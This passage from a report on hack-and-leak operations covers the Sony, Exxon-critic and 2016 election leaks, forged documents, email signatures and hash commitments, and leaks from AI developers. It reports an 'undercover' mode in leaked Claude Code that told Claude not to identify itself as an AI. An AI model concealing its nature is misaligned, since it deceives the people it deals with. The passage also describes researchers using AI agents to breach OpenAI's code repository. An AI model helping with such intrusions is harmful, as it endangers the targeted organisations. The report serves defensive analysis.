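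Some of the material also helped people the hackers probably hadn't considered. Leaked emails described a film industry campaign against Google that included support for state attorneys general investigating the company. A week after the press reported this, Google sued Mississippi's attorney general.

On 14 December Sony's lawyer, David Boies, wrote to news organisations demanding that they destroy the stolen files and threatening to hold them responsible for any damage. Major outlets kept reporting on the files, and on the letter itself, and Sony did not sue them. Two days later the hackers threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Large cinema chains pulled out, and Sony cancelled the film's Christmas release. After criticism from Obama and others, Sony reversed its decision and released the film online and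 in a few hundred independent cinemas.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack on 19 December. Some security researchers doubted this at the time, partly because the hackers' first message to the company asked for money and did not mention the film. In 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part. North Korea denies involvement, and Park has never stood trial.

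The harm done by the Sony leak is hard to separate from the harm done by the destruction of computers and the threats of violence. Pascal left because of the leaked emails, while Sony withdrew the film because of the threats. Sony spent about $15 million on investigation and repairs in the first few weeks, and it would probably have spent most of that even if the hackers had published nothing.

### The hacking of Exxon's critics

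In January 2016 climate campaigners and lawyers met in New York to discuss how to hold ExxonMobil accountable for climate change. Journalists had recently reported that the company's scientists had warned executives about global warming decades earlier. About a month after the meeting, one participant, Kert Davies, received an email that seemed to come from Facebook and contained the text "you have 5 poke" (Beaumont, 2026, *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*). He clicked on some links in this and similar messages before he became suspicious.

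Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, paid hackers, including a group in India, to break into accounts for his clients. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, wire fraud and identity theft, and a judge sentenced him in 2023 to 80 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*, some of the campaigners' stolen documents reached the press and led to articles about the New York and Massachusetts investigations of Exxon. Citizen Lab's *Jail Time for Private Detective* describes how researchers traced the hackers to BellTroX, a Delhi company whose staff used their own résumés as bait in test messages.

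A leaked private email about the January meeting described a goal of convincing the public that Exxon was a "corrupt institution". Exxon and some Republican lawmakers cited it as evidence that activists and prosecutors were colluding, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. is trying to unravel a hacking plot* (2025). Exxon also publicised the email on its website (WYSO, 2023) and cited stolen documents in court, according to E&E News' *Court papers link Exxon to climate hacking ring for first time*. None of this shows that Exxon knew about the hacking.

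Claims about who ordered the hacking are still allegations. Prosecutors say a Washington lobbying firm, acting for a large oil company, gave targets to another Israeli investigator, Amit Forlit. They say there is a "strong circumstantial case" that he passed a list of at least 128 targets to Azari, and that the firm paid Forlit $16 million between 2013 and 2018, according to DeSmog (2026). Prosecutors did not name the companies, but Forlit's lawyer said the allegation concerned DCI Group and its client ExxonMobil. Reuters, as summarised by Uren, cited a source who said DCI had shared the stolen information with Exxon before leaking it.

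DCI and Exxon deny involvement. Forlit pleaded not guilty after Britain extradited him in spring 2026 (Clark, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*, 2026). In October he was still awaiting trial in New York (SEJ, *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal*, 2026).

The leaks gave Exxon an argument but no clear victory. New York lost its case against the company in 2019 because the judge ruled that the state had failed to prove Exxon misled investors, and the campaigners' emails had little bearing on that question. States and towns have since filed dozens of other climate lawsuits against oil companies. The harm to the campaigners was more visible. Azari's victims described anxiety, sleeplessness and fear. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab says such intrusions encourage self-censorship, which is plausible, but nobody has counted how many campaigners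 stopped speaking out.

### Why the votes of 2016 remain in dispute

A leak's effect on opinion is harder to trace than resignations, court filings and legal bills, because changes of mind mostly leave no record. Donald Trump won the 2016 election by fewer than 80,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, so the leaks could have changed the result through an effect far too small for ordinary polls to detect.

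The leaked emails also competed with other news. WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails about an hour after the press published a recording of Trump boasting about grabbing women. Eleven days before the vote, the FBI director announced that the bureau was examining more of Clinton's emails in a separate investigation, which voters could easily confuse with the leaks.

The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that the releases probably mattered, because they shaped press coverage and supplied questions for the televised debates. Sceptics reply that most voters had already decided and that the keenest readers of the emails already disliked Clinton. Both arguments rest on how voters are likely to behave, and neither side has counted the votes that changed. Other consequences are not disputed. Conspiracy theorists decided that references to pizza in Podesta's emails were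 code for child abuse, and in December 2016 a man who believed them fired a rifle inside a Washington restaurant.

A good study would need a comparison group who were exposed to the same other news but not the leak. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a story based on leaked documents, a similar story without the leaked details, or nothing relevant. This would isolate the effect of reading the story but miss the effect of weeks of coverage, and it would work badly once most participants had heard the news elsewhere.

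Another approach is to compare people whom pollsters happened to interview just before a release with people they interviewed just after it. Measuring a change in a candidate's support to within one point would take about 19,000 interviews on each side of the release. Krosnick's November 2009 poll happened to overlap the East Anglia release, but splitting it into two halves would give a margin of error of nearly six points on the difference. Even a large sample could not separate the effect of a leak from the effect of other news that broke the same evening, as it did when Podesta's emails were released.

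Researchers could get around this by using differences in coverage. If some regional newspapers covered a leak heavily and others ignored it for reasons unrelated to their readers' politics, researchers could compare the two groups of readers by interviewing the same people repeatedly. The interviews would have to start before anyone knew there would be a leak.

### What made the damage large

Candid language did the most obvious harm. Jones's "trick", Pascal's jokes and the campaigners' "corrupt institution" were short enough for a headline, and each seemed to reveal what the writers really thought. Such language is not necessarily evidence of wrongdoing. Jones was describing a graph, and the campaigners were doing their ordinary work of planning a campaign.

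The leaks also came out while decisions were pending, so opponents could use the files immediately. Negotiators were about to meet in Copenhagen, and state prosecutors were investigating Exxon. The quotations also fitted a story that opponents already had. Sceptics' blogs had spent years accusing climate scientists of exaggeration, and Exxon's lawyers were already looking for grounds to resist the investigations. No comparable group was waiting for Sony's emails, but the entertainment press was keen to write about film stars.

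Slow replies probably made things worse at East Anglia, though the evidence is weaker. The university had two days' warning, and scientists at RealClimate explained the "trick" within a day or so of the emails spreading, but the university's own review took until the following July. Sony replied quickly and aggressively, which did not help it. A fast reply needs to answer the accusation, which is hard when the leaked remark means exactly what it appears to mean.

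In November 2011, days before another climate summit, in Durban, someone published about 5,000 more emails from the East Anglia unit. The language was just as candid, and the same bloggers were ready to use it, but the emails attracted far less attention. By then the inquiries had reported, and journalists could look up what the scientists had meant. That explains only part of the difference, because a second scandal about the same people is less novel, and the thief may also have used the best material first.

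These cases are famous because they caused trouble, so they are a poor guide to how often leaks do. Researchers rarely study leaked archives that nobody read, and some of those probably contained candid emails too. An AI developer's messages about whether a model is ready for release would discuss an undecided question in blunt language, and the industry has many organised critics. Any estimate of the damage from leaking such messages is conjecture.

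## Forged documents and tests of authenticity

The leaked messages that hurt the East Anglia scientists, Sony's executives and Exxon's critics were genuine. When stolen files contain nothing as damaging, leakers can alter a document or forge one. Readers who have never seen the originals then have to work out what is real. Technical tests can help, but they work much better on email than on the chat messages and internal documents that an AI developer holds.

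### Four kinds of falsification

The simplest falsification is an invented document, which requires no hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against critics at home and abroad. The campaign had at least hundreds of staff, and its methods included forging documents and impersonating American officials. OpenAI learned of it because someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports. The forgeries included court documents, according to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026), and the campaign also made up an obituary.

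Forgers can also edit a genuine document. This requires stealing the document and taking more care, but the genuine text around a few changed words makes them more credible. The best-documented case is a report by the journalist David Satter, which somebody stole and rewrote in 2016.

A false label can mislead people without any change to the file. After the Handala group released Kash Patel's emails, a video that supposedly showed him dancing spread online. According to Particle News, fact-checkers traced it to posts older than the hack and found that the man was not Patel. The folder of 2002 documents among the Macron files was also mislabeled, as are counterfeit copies of leaked code. A false label can also name the wrong author. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes a fake Israeli think tank that credited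 articles to researchers who had not written them.

Hackers can place a false statement on a genuine official channel. In May 2017, hackers broke into the Qatar News Agency's website and posted fake remarks by the emir, including friendly words about Iran. Qatar quickly disowned the remarks, but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept reporting them. Less than two weeks later, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar. These countries already had disputes with Qatar, so the fake remarks may have been more a pretext than a cause.

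*Hackers Defaced the FBI Jobs Site* (Torpey, 2026) reports a milder American case, in which the extortion group ShinyHunters replaced the FBI's page for job applicants with a fake seizure notice in September 2026. The notice named the hackers, so it was clearly not from the FBI. But someone with that access could presumably post a less obvious fake, and readers who checked the official website would find it there.

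### How somebody rewrote David Satter's report

Satter is an American critic of the Russian government, which banned him from the country in 2013. On 7 October 2016 he clicked on a fake Google security warning and typed in his password. He had temporarily switched off two-factor authentication, which would have required a second proof of identity. Someone using a server in Romania logged in to his account shortly afterwards.

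On 22 October CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hacktivists, posted several of Satter's documents on its blog. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) compared them with the originals, which Satter supplied. Most showed no sign of tampering, but one was heavily altered. The release was therefore a tainted leak, a set of mostly genuine stolen documents with altered or invented ones mixed in.

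The altered document was a report to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grantmaker, on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster that the US government funds. The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, on history, economics and politics. The forger wanted the project to look like a secret campaign to pay Russian journalists for attacks on Vladimir Putin, and made four sorts of change:

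- The forger removed or reworded mentions of Radio Liberty, so that the project no longer seemed to belong to one broadcaster. A note about a translator went too, along with a remark about the risks of writing without a full-time job.
- Ten more articles brought the list to 24. Almost all of them were real articles from other publications, mostly about the wealth of Putin's associates. Several were the work of Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician and anti-corruption campaigner, who now seemed to be taking American money.
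- The forger changed dates and totals to fit the longer list.
- One added entry described an article that the newspaper *Vedomosti* would supposedly publish on 24 or 25 October, after CyberBerkut's post.

The last change could mean that the forger had access to surveillance of the journalist, but Citizen Lab never found an article that matched the description, so the forger may have guessed or made it up.

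Nearly every article added to the report existed, and a reporter could have found it. The only false claim was that Satter's project had paid for the articles, and nobody could check that without the original report. CyberBerkut also posted the document as screen captures, which lack the hidden data about dates and authors that word-processing files often contain. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, cited the report as evidence of more than 20 articles meant to discredit Putin and his entourage, and quoted people who alleged a CIA plot to start a revolution.

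CyberBerkut had similarly released altered files from the Open Society Foundations, another American grantmaker, in November 2015. DCLeaks, a GRU front on the same side as CyberBerkut, later published some of the same documents without the changes, and *Foreign Policy* magazine noticed the differences. Citizen Lab then confirmed them against originals from the foundations. The forger had added Navalny's organisation to a budget but put a sum of money in the column for approval dates. In a strategy paper, the forger had changed "news site" to "news sites" but left the "an" in front of it.

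Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence of Russian government sponsorship but nothing conclusive. In 2018 the British government listed CyberBerkut among the names the GRU used.

In both cases the forgeries mainly hurt people whose own accounts had not been hacked. Navalny knew that he had not taken the money, but only Satter and the foundations had the documents to prove it, and an organisation in their position may be unwilling or legally unable to publish an original. This is conjecture, but an AI developer's files could be used in the same way against an outside evaluator, for example by adding a payment to a genuine budget. The evaluator would then depend on the developer to produce the real budget.

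### Fake leaks made with ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned a group of Russian accounts. It named their operation Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", a persona the operators used. The announcement described activity in several Latin American countries, most of it aimed at damaging Ukraine's reputation and some at influencing politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Through Mia Clark, the operators also ran a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

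Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and certain claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted them. A hack-and-leak operation needs a victim with something worth stealing, whereas these operators could write documents that appeared to reveal whatever they wanted.

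OpenAI rated Dark Clark in Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far an influence operation spreads, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted. The rating came mostly from a forged instruction to schools rather than from the fake leaks. Using a fake email address that purported to belong to an education authority in Lima, the operators told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

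The operators' accounts of their success are unreliable. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI checked some claims against public sources, which supports the Peruvian story. But it can see only what people do with its products, so it may have missed documents the operators forged without ChatGPT. NPR reported that fakes were a minority of the operators' work with AI, and OpenAI concluded that the operation closely resembled operations from before AI.

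Forged leaks about AI developers are also possible. OpenAI's report on Chinese influence operations about American AI describes a similar tactic, in which a network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. A company facing such a claim has to show that a theft did not happen, which is harder than showing that a particular file is fake. It is unclear whether fakes of this kind change many people's minds, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

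### Why a random check misses forgeries

A reporter who receives a large archive might check some files at random and, if they are all genuine, trust the rest. Suppose that the archive contains 1,000 files, that 5 are forgeries, and that the reporter checks 50. Imagine marking the 50 files first and then scattering the forgeries among the 1,000. The first forgery misses the marked files with probability 950/1,000, the next with probability 949/999, and so on. The chance that all five miss is

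950/1,000 × 949/999 × 948/998 × 947/997 × 946/996 ≈ 0.77.

If five of 1,000 leaked files are false, a reporter who checks 50 at random has a 77 per cent chance of finding none of them. The reporter would need to check about 450 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one file is false, as Citizen Lab found in Satter's case, a reporter who checks 50 will miss it 95 per cent of the time.

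If a reporter checks 50 files at random and all are genuine, the archive is unlikely to be mostly fake, and the source probably had access to the victim's files. But a tainted leak is designed to pass this test, because it mixes a few forgeries into mostly genuine files.

Forgers want people to read their forgeries, so a forged file is far more likely than an average file to end up in the headline. A story usually rests on a handful of documents, and the reporter should check each of them individually, which takes much less work than checking every file in the leak. But each check requires something to compare the document with, such as the original, a second copy from another source, or a signature.

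### What an email signature proves

Most email carries a signature that can settle the matter for a single message. Engineers designed the system, DomainKeys Identified Mail or DKIM, to help mail providers catch spammers who forge a sender's address. It works like this:

1. The operator of a mail domain, such as gmail.com, creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key on its mail servers and publishes the public key in the domain name system, the internet's public directory.
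2. When a user sends a message, the server computes a hash of the body, including any attachments. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing a single comma in the data produces a completely different one.
3. The server adds the body's hash to a new line in the message's header, the block of technical information that mail programs usually hide. It then hashes this line together with other header lines, which must include the sender's address and usually include the recipient, subject and date. It signs the result with the private key.
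4. The receiving server reads the sender's domain from the signature, fetches the public key and checks that the signature and both hashes match the message.

In the most common version, the signing server treats the final hash as a number *h* and computes *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The real system also adds padding to *h*. The public key consists of *n* and another number, *e*. Anyone can compute *s*ᵉ mod *n*, and if the result is *h*, whoever made the signature knew *d*. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out *d* from a large enough public key.

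Anyone with the public key can run this check at any time. The signature stays in the header, so a thief who copies the whole message also gets the signature. Large providers have used the same key for years, and even after a provider removes an old public key from the directory, someone may have saved a copy. The signature was meant to help a server decide within seconds whether to accept a message, but it also lets strangers authenticate the message a decade later.

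In October 2016 an interviewer asked Donna Brazile, the interim chair of the Democratic National Committee, about a leaked Podesta email in which she offered the Clinton campaign a question in advance. She suggested that the emails might be doctored. The security researcher Robert Graham checked the cryptographic signature on a message in that exchange and found it valid, which it would not have been if the thieves had changed the message.

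A valid signature shows that the domain's server sent the message in that form, but not who wrote it, so someone who had broken into an account could send a false message that was validly signed. An invalid signature does not prove forgery, because mailing lists and security filters often alter messages in transit. Many genuine emails have no signature. The server adds it when the message goes out, so the copy in the author's "sent" folder usually lacks one, and some companies' servers do not sign messages between colleagues. Screenshots and printouts do not preserve the signature. In 2022 the *Washington Post* asked two security experts to examine about 129,000 emails on a copy of a drive from Hunter Biden's laptop, and the one who verified more could confirm only about 22,000.

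TechCrunch, a technology site, used the same method on Patel's emails and verified several through the signatures in their headers, according to The Slop News. This showed that Handala had real messages from the account, but the verified emails were a small part of the release, and the check did not establish that the others were authentic. A Justice Department official also told Reuters that the material appeared authentic, and no forged email seems to have been found.

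Most workplace chat offers no comparable check. When an employee posts a message in Slack or Microsoft Teams, the provider's server stores it. Encryption protects the message in transit and confirms the server's identity to each user's computer, but it leaves no signature on the message itself. An export is essentially a text file with names and times, so anyone can add a line to it. Only the employer or the provider can compare it with the stored original, and outsiders would have to trust their result.

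Some private messaging apps deliberately avoid signatures. Signal authenticates each message with a code made from a secret that both people in the conversation hold. The recipient knows that the other person wrote the message, but neither can prove it to a third person, because either could have produced the code.

An AI developer's staff messages are the easiest of its files to forge convincingly, especially for someone who has stolen thousands of genuine ones and can imitate how each employee writes.

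### Publishing the old keys

In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to change its DKIM keys regularly and publish each old private key after retiring it, so that email signatures would not serve as lasting proof of authenticity. Mail servers could still verify messages, because they check signatures on arrival, while the current key is secret. Once an old key was public, anyone could use it to sign any message and give it an old date. A valid signature would then no longer prove that a stolen email was genuine, and the victim could plausibly deny having written it.

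Green argued that DKIM unintentionally lets thieves and blackmailers prove to a buyer or a newspaper that a private email is real, although neither the sender nor the recipient agreed to make a permanently verifiable statement.

Publishing old signing keys would make it harder to tell real emails from fake ones. Reporters would lose their best test, and so would a victim trying to show that a leak had been altered. If somebody altered a stolen email today and published the full message, the broken signature would at least raise suspicion. With the old key, the forger could alter the email and sign it again. Powerful people could also disown genuine messages that the public ought to see, as Brazile might have done.

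The protection would also be incomplete. A thief who steals a message before the provider publishes the key could immediately publish a hash of it or have a reporter check its signature. This would matter most in a quick operation like the one against the Democrats, where some thefts and releases were only weeks apart.

Publishing signing keys also seems to bring less benefit than one might expect. Few of the victims described so far denied that their emails were genuine, and some of those who cast doubt on them did so without cryptography. Readers tend to believe a leak because it sounds right, and very few check signatures. An AI developer worried about forgeries would probably lose more than it gained by publishing its own keys.

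### Fingerprints recorded in advance

A developer can prepare its own authenticity test with hash commitments, which could cover chat messages and internal reports as well as email. The developer computes a fingerprint of each document when someone writes it, and stores the fingerprint somewhere the developer cannot later alter it, such as in a public log or with a notary. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the text, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document that has the same fingerprint.

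If a document is short or predictable, an outsider can work out its contents from a plain hash by guessing. For example, if a memo contains only the words "Release approved" or "Release refused", they can hash both phrases and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a salt, a long random string, to each document before hashing it, so that nobody can test a guess without knowing the salt.

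Suppose a genuine memo reports that a model refused 96 of 100 dangerous requests, and hackers publish a copy that changes the figure to 69. The developer publishes the original memo and its salt. Any reporter can then hash the two together and check that the result matches a fingerprint deposited months before the leak. The hackers' version, hashed with the same salt, does not match.

The developer can publish a single fingerprint for a whole day's documents by hashing their fingerprints together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. To show later that one document was among 1,000, it needs to reveal only that document, its salt and about ten intermediate hashes. Browser makers have relied on public logs with this structure for years to catch fraudulent website certificates. The developer can also fingerprint each paragraph separately, which lets it prove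 what one disputed paragraph said without publishing the rest.

The method shows only that the developer held a certain text on a certain date, so a different text in a leak may also be real. The memo with the figure of 69 might be an earlier draft, corrected after someone found a mistake in the test. The developer could rule this out only if it had also recorded its drafts. A dishonest company could also deposit a flattering version of an embarrassing memo and produce it when the real one leaked.

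An invented document is even harder to disprove. If hackers publish a memo that appears nowhere in the developer's records, the developer can point to its absence, but an employee could have written it on a personal laptop or sent it through Signal. The memo's absence is stronger evidence of forgery when record-keeping is more complete and automatic, though the company would still struggle to persuade a hostile audience that its records had missed nothing.

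The record also lets a thief who steals a document together with its salt prove that the copy is genuine, by computing the fingerprint and finding it in the public log. Chat systems normally prevent thieves from proving this. Storing the salts on a separate system from the documents reduces the risk, but a thief who can reach model weights or executives' mailboxes might be able to reach that system as well. Anyone with the salt could also test guesses about a short document they had not stolen.

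These mathematical properties are well established. Whether a commitment would persuade the public during a scandal is conjecture. It would probably help most with editors and courts, who have a reason to do the calculation or hire someone who can.

### The cost of a correction

A target that can prove a forgery may still hesitate to do so. If hackers publish 1,000 files and the company denounces 5 of them, readers will assume that the other 995 are genuine. The company has then checked the whole archive for reporters, who could not have done so themselves. Satter's cooperation with Citizen Lab had this effect on a small scale, since the comparison exposed the forged report and also found no observable tampering in the other documents.

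Refusing to comment avoids confirming anything, but it leaves the forgery unchallenged, and readers may take the silence as an admission. It can also be unfair to third parties such as Navalny, who would have gained nothing from a policy of never discussing stolen documents.

A target can also warn that a leak contains fakes without listing them. Macron's campaign did this, which probably made journalists more cautious, but the genuine files in that leak were dull. When genuine documents are damaging, reporters will ask about them one at a time, and a general warning will no longer be enough. A target that suggests a genuine document is forged also risks being exposed by a DKIM signature, a second copy or a former employee.

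The company could try to keep readers from taking its silence as confirmation that a file is real. It could announce beforehand that it will correct only forgeries that endanger people or accuse outsiders, and that its silence about other files means nothing. This would work only if it sometimes left harmless forgeries uncorrected. If it corrected every forgery it found, readers would soon treat silence as confirmation despite the announcement.

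Timing makes it harder to decide whether to correct a forgery. Citizen Lab published its comparison seven months after CyberBerkut posted Satter's report, long after Russian state media had used it. Citizen Lab also warned, citing earlier studies, that directly refuting a rumour can help to spread it by making it more familiar. Later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect, so it is a weak reason for staying silent. A stronger reason is that correcting some files suggests the rest are genuine. A target with little to hide can correct forgeries immediately and in detail, but one whose genuine files are damaging has to decide whether the forgery is worse than the truth, and may have only hours to do so.

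## How AI developers' material has got out since 2023

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed case of someone stealing material from an AI developer and publishing it to influence opinion. But outsiders have repeatedly accessed the kind of material such an operation would need, including staff messages, source code and an unreleased model.

Since 2023, AI developers' material has got out through staff accounts, publishing errors, software suppliers and contractors. The table sorts eight incidents by these weak points, although some involved more than one.

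| Incident | Weak point | What outsiders could reach | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | Probably a staff account | Discussions of OpenAI's technologies | Not public | About 15 months after the staff |
| OpenAI's private code, July 2026 | Staff accounts, through a login flaw | The main internal code repository | Hacktron, which broke in as a test | 50 days after the break-in |
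| Microsoft's AI research storage, 2020 to 2023 | Publishing error | 38 terabytes, including staff messages | Wiz, a security company | About three months after Microsoft |
| Anthropic's drafts, March 2026 | Publishing error | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Two outside researchers | The day Anthropic learned |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Publishing error | Nearly 2,000 source code files | An outside researcher | Within hours |
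| OpenAI employees' devices, May 2026 | Software supplier | Credentials in some code repositories | OpenAI | Two days after the attack |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Contractor, through a software supplier | Private data of a company that supplies AI developers | The hackers advertised it | About a week after the attack |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Contractor | Use of a restricted model | Bloomberg reported it | About two weeks after access began |

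### Staff accounts

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied discussions from its staff forum, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. How the hacker got in is not public. A stolen staff account is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, according to the *New York Times* report that The Star carried. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The newspaper did not report the basis for that belief, and because OpenAI did not call the FBI, no government investigator tested it.

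The theft started an argument inside OpenAI, where some employees feared that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI from causing serious harm, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said that the company gave a leak of other information as the reason, but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

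The public learned of the theft in July 2024, when two people described it anonymously to the *Times*. If the hacker had published the forum discussions before then, readers would have learned both what the researchers had written and that OpenAI had kept quiet about the break-in. Concealing a theft therefore gives the thief more to reveal, though this is conjecture.

A test in July 2026 went much further. Three researchers from Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes as a small firm in India, reached OpenAI's private code in under 72 hours. The three, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, give the sequence in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026):

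1. OpenAI's public help forum runs on Discourse, an open-source discussion program. Discourse passed certain uploaded images to another open-source program, libheif, which had a known flaw. Its developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier, but the forum's copy lacked the fix. By uploading a specially made image, the researchers could run their own commands on the forum's server.
2. People could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Because of a mistake in OpenAI's login system, whoever controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in there, including employees.
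3. Some employees had connected their accounts to GitHub, the service where OpenAI keeps its code. The researchers used one employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to propose a harmless change to the company's main internal repository. Then they stopped.

Anthropic's Claude helped with the first step. Opus 4.8 found that the fix was missing but failed to produce a working attack against the forum's defences. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and the researchers had a working attack by the next morning. AI agents now make intrusions cheaper: Hacktron spent under $3,000 on AI for a campaign that also covered Slack, Meta and GitHub, according to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*.

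The researchers reported the problem within hours, and OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours later. On 1 September it paid them $6,500 and said the money was for the login flaw, because its reward programme excluded attacks on the forum. Hacktron published its account on 13 September. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw.

Hacktron sells security services and benefits from a dramatic story, but OpenAI's payment and fix support the main claim. The repository's contents are less certain. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which sources said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers say they deliberately avoided learning anything sensitive, so they cannot confirm this.

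Hacktron also pointed out that people can connect ChatGPT and Codex to Slack and email. The team did not test whether any employee's account was connected to them. If one was, an intruder could have read the kind of candid messages that hurt Sony and the climate scientists without breaking into the mail server. When an AI assistant has access to an employee's code, chat and email, an intruder needs only one login to reach all three.

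### Publishing errors

In 2020 AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. They had set it up wrongly, so it gave anyone access to their entire storage account, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages. Visitors could also change or delete files. The cloud security company Wiz noticed this in June 2023 and told Microsoft, which disabled the link two days later. Wiz published its findings that September. Microsoft said the mistake had exposed no customer data, but for almost three years anyone could have collected the staff messages without hacking.

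Anthropic made a similar mistake with its blog. The software it used to manage the blog made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately found the files. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 that Anthropic had never published on its sites. *Fortune* told Anthropic on 26 March 2026, and the company closed the file store to the public that day and blamed human error. Nolan does not say how long the store had been open.

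Most of the files were unused images and logos. The others included a plan for a retreat for European chief executives at an English manor house, and a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The important file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the public did not know existed. The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that such models could help attackers outpace defenders. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

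This gave Anthropic's critics little to use against the company. The draft lacked the gap that Shires thinks a scandal needs, because it showed that Anthropic was worried about its product and planned a cautious release. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it restricted the model to a small group of partners. A draft that played down a danger the company privately acknowledged would have been much more useful to a hostile publisher. Anthropic still lost control over when and how it announced the model because of the leak.

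Five days after *Fortune*'s report, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, that accidentally included a source map, a file that lets programmers trace the compressed code customers run back to the original. Anyone who downloaded the update could recover the readable source code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced the discovery on X, and the code had spread widely before Anthropic began sending takedown requests. The company called it a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. The leaked code was for the program that runs on customers' computers, and no model weights were included.

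Some of the code embarrassed Anthropic. Readers found an "undercover" mode that instructed Claude not to identify itself as an AI when Anthropic's employees used it on public software projects. Programmers who wanted to know whether a machine had written a contribution had reason to object. Readers searched the code for awkward passages much as reporters searched the Podesta emails, although nobody had stolen it to damage Anthropic.

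Within days of the Claude Code leak, the security company Zscaler found a GitHub page that offered the leaked code but delivered malware, including a program that steals passwords. Reporters and researchers would run the same risk with a deliberate leak from an AI developer, especially if they searched for copies after the original page had disappeared.

### Software suppliers

Most software includes packages that other people write and give away, so an attacker who adds malicious code to a popular package can reach every organisation that installs it. On 11 May 2026 an attacker did this to 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. The attacker published two malicious versions of each within minutes, according to the advisory quoted in Backlist's *Supply-chain compromise hits 42 TanStack npm packages* (2026).

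The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. It then accessed some of the internal code repositories they could open and copied what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) calls "limited credential material". The company said that the attacker had taken no other code and that it had found no evidence of access to user data or later misuse of the credentials.

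Those repositories also held code-signing certificates, which computers use to check that a program comes from OpenAI. With a stolen certificate, a criminal could try to pass off malware as the ChatGPT app. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. In contrast to 2023, it announced all this two days after the attack, though it had little choice this time because it needed its customers to act.

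OpenAI had recently dealt with a similar incident. Hackread reported that the company had replaced its Mac certificates after downloading a compromised version of Axios, another popular package. OpenAI then began introducing settings that include a minimum age for new packages, which gives the community time to spot malicious ones. The rollout was unfinished in May, and the two affected devices did not yet have the settings.

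The attacker probably did not target OpenAI specifically, since the same packages went to anyone who downloaded them. Thieves with no interest in AI can therefore acquire an AI developer's credentials and sell them to someone who is interested. It is unknown whether this has happened. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, but the public account is the company's own, and if its logs were incomplete, it could have missed misuse when it reported "no evidence" of it.

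### Contractors

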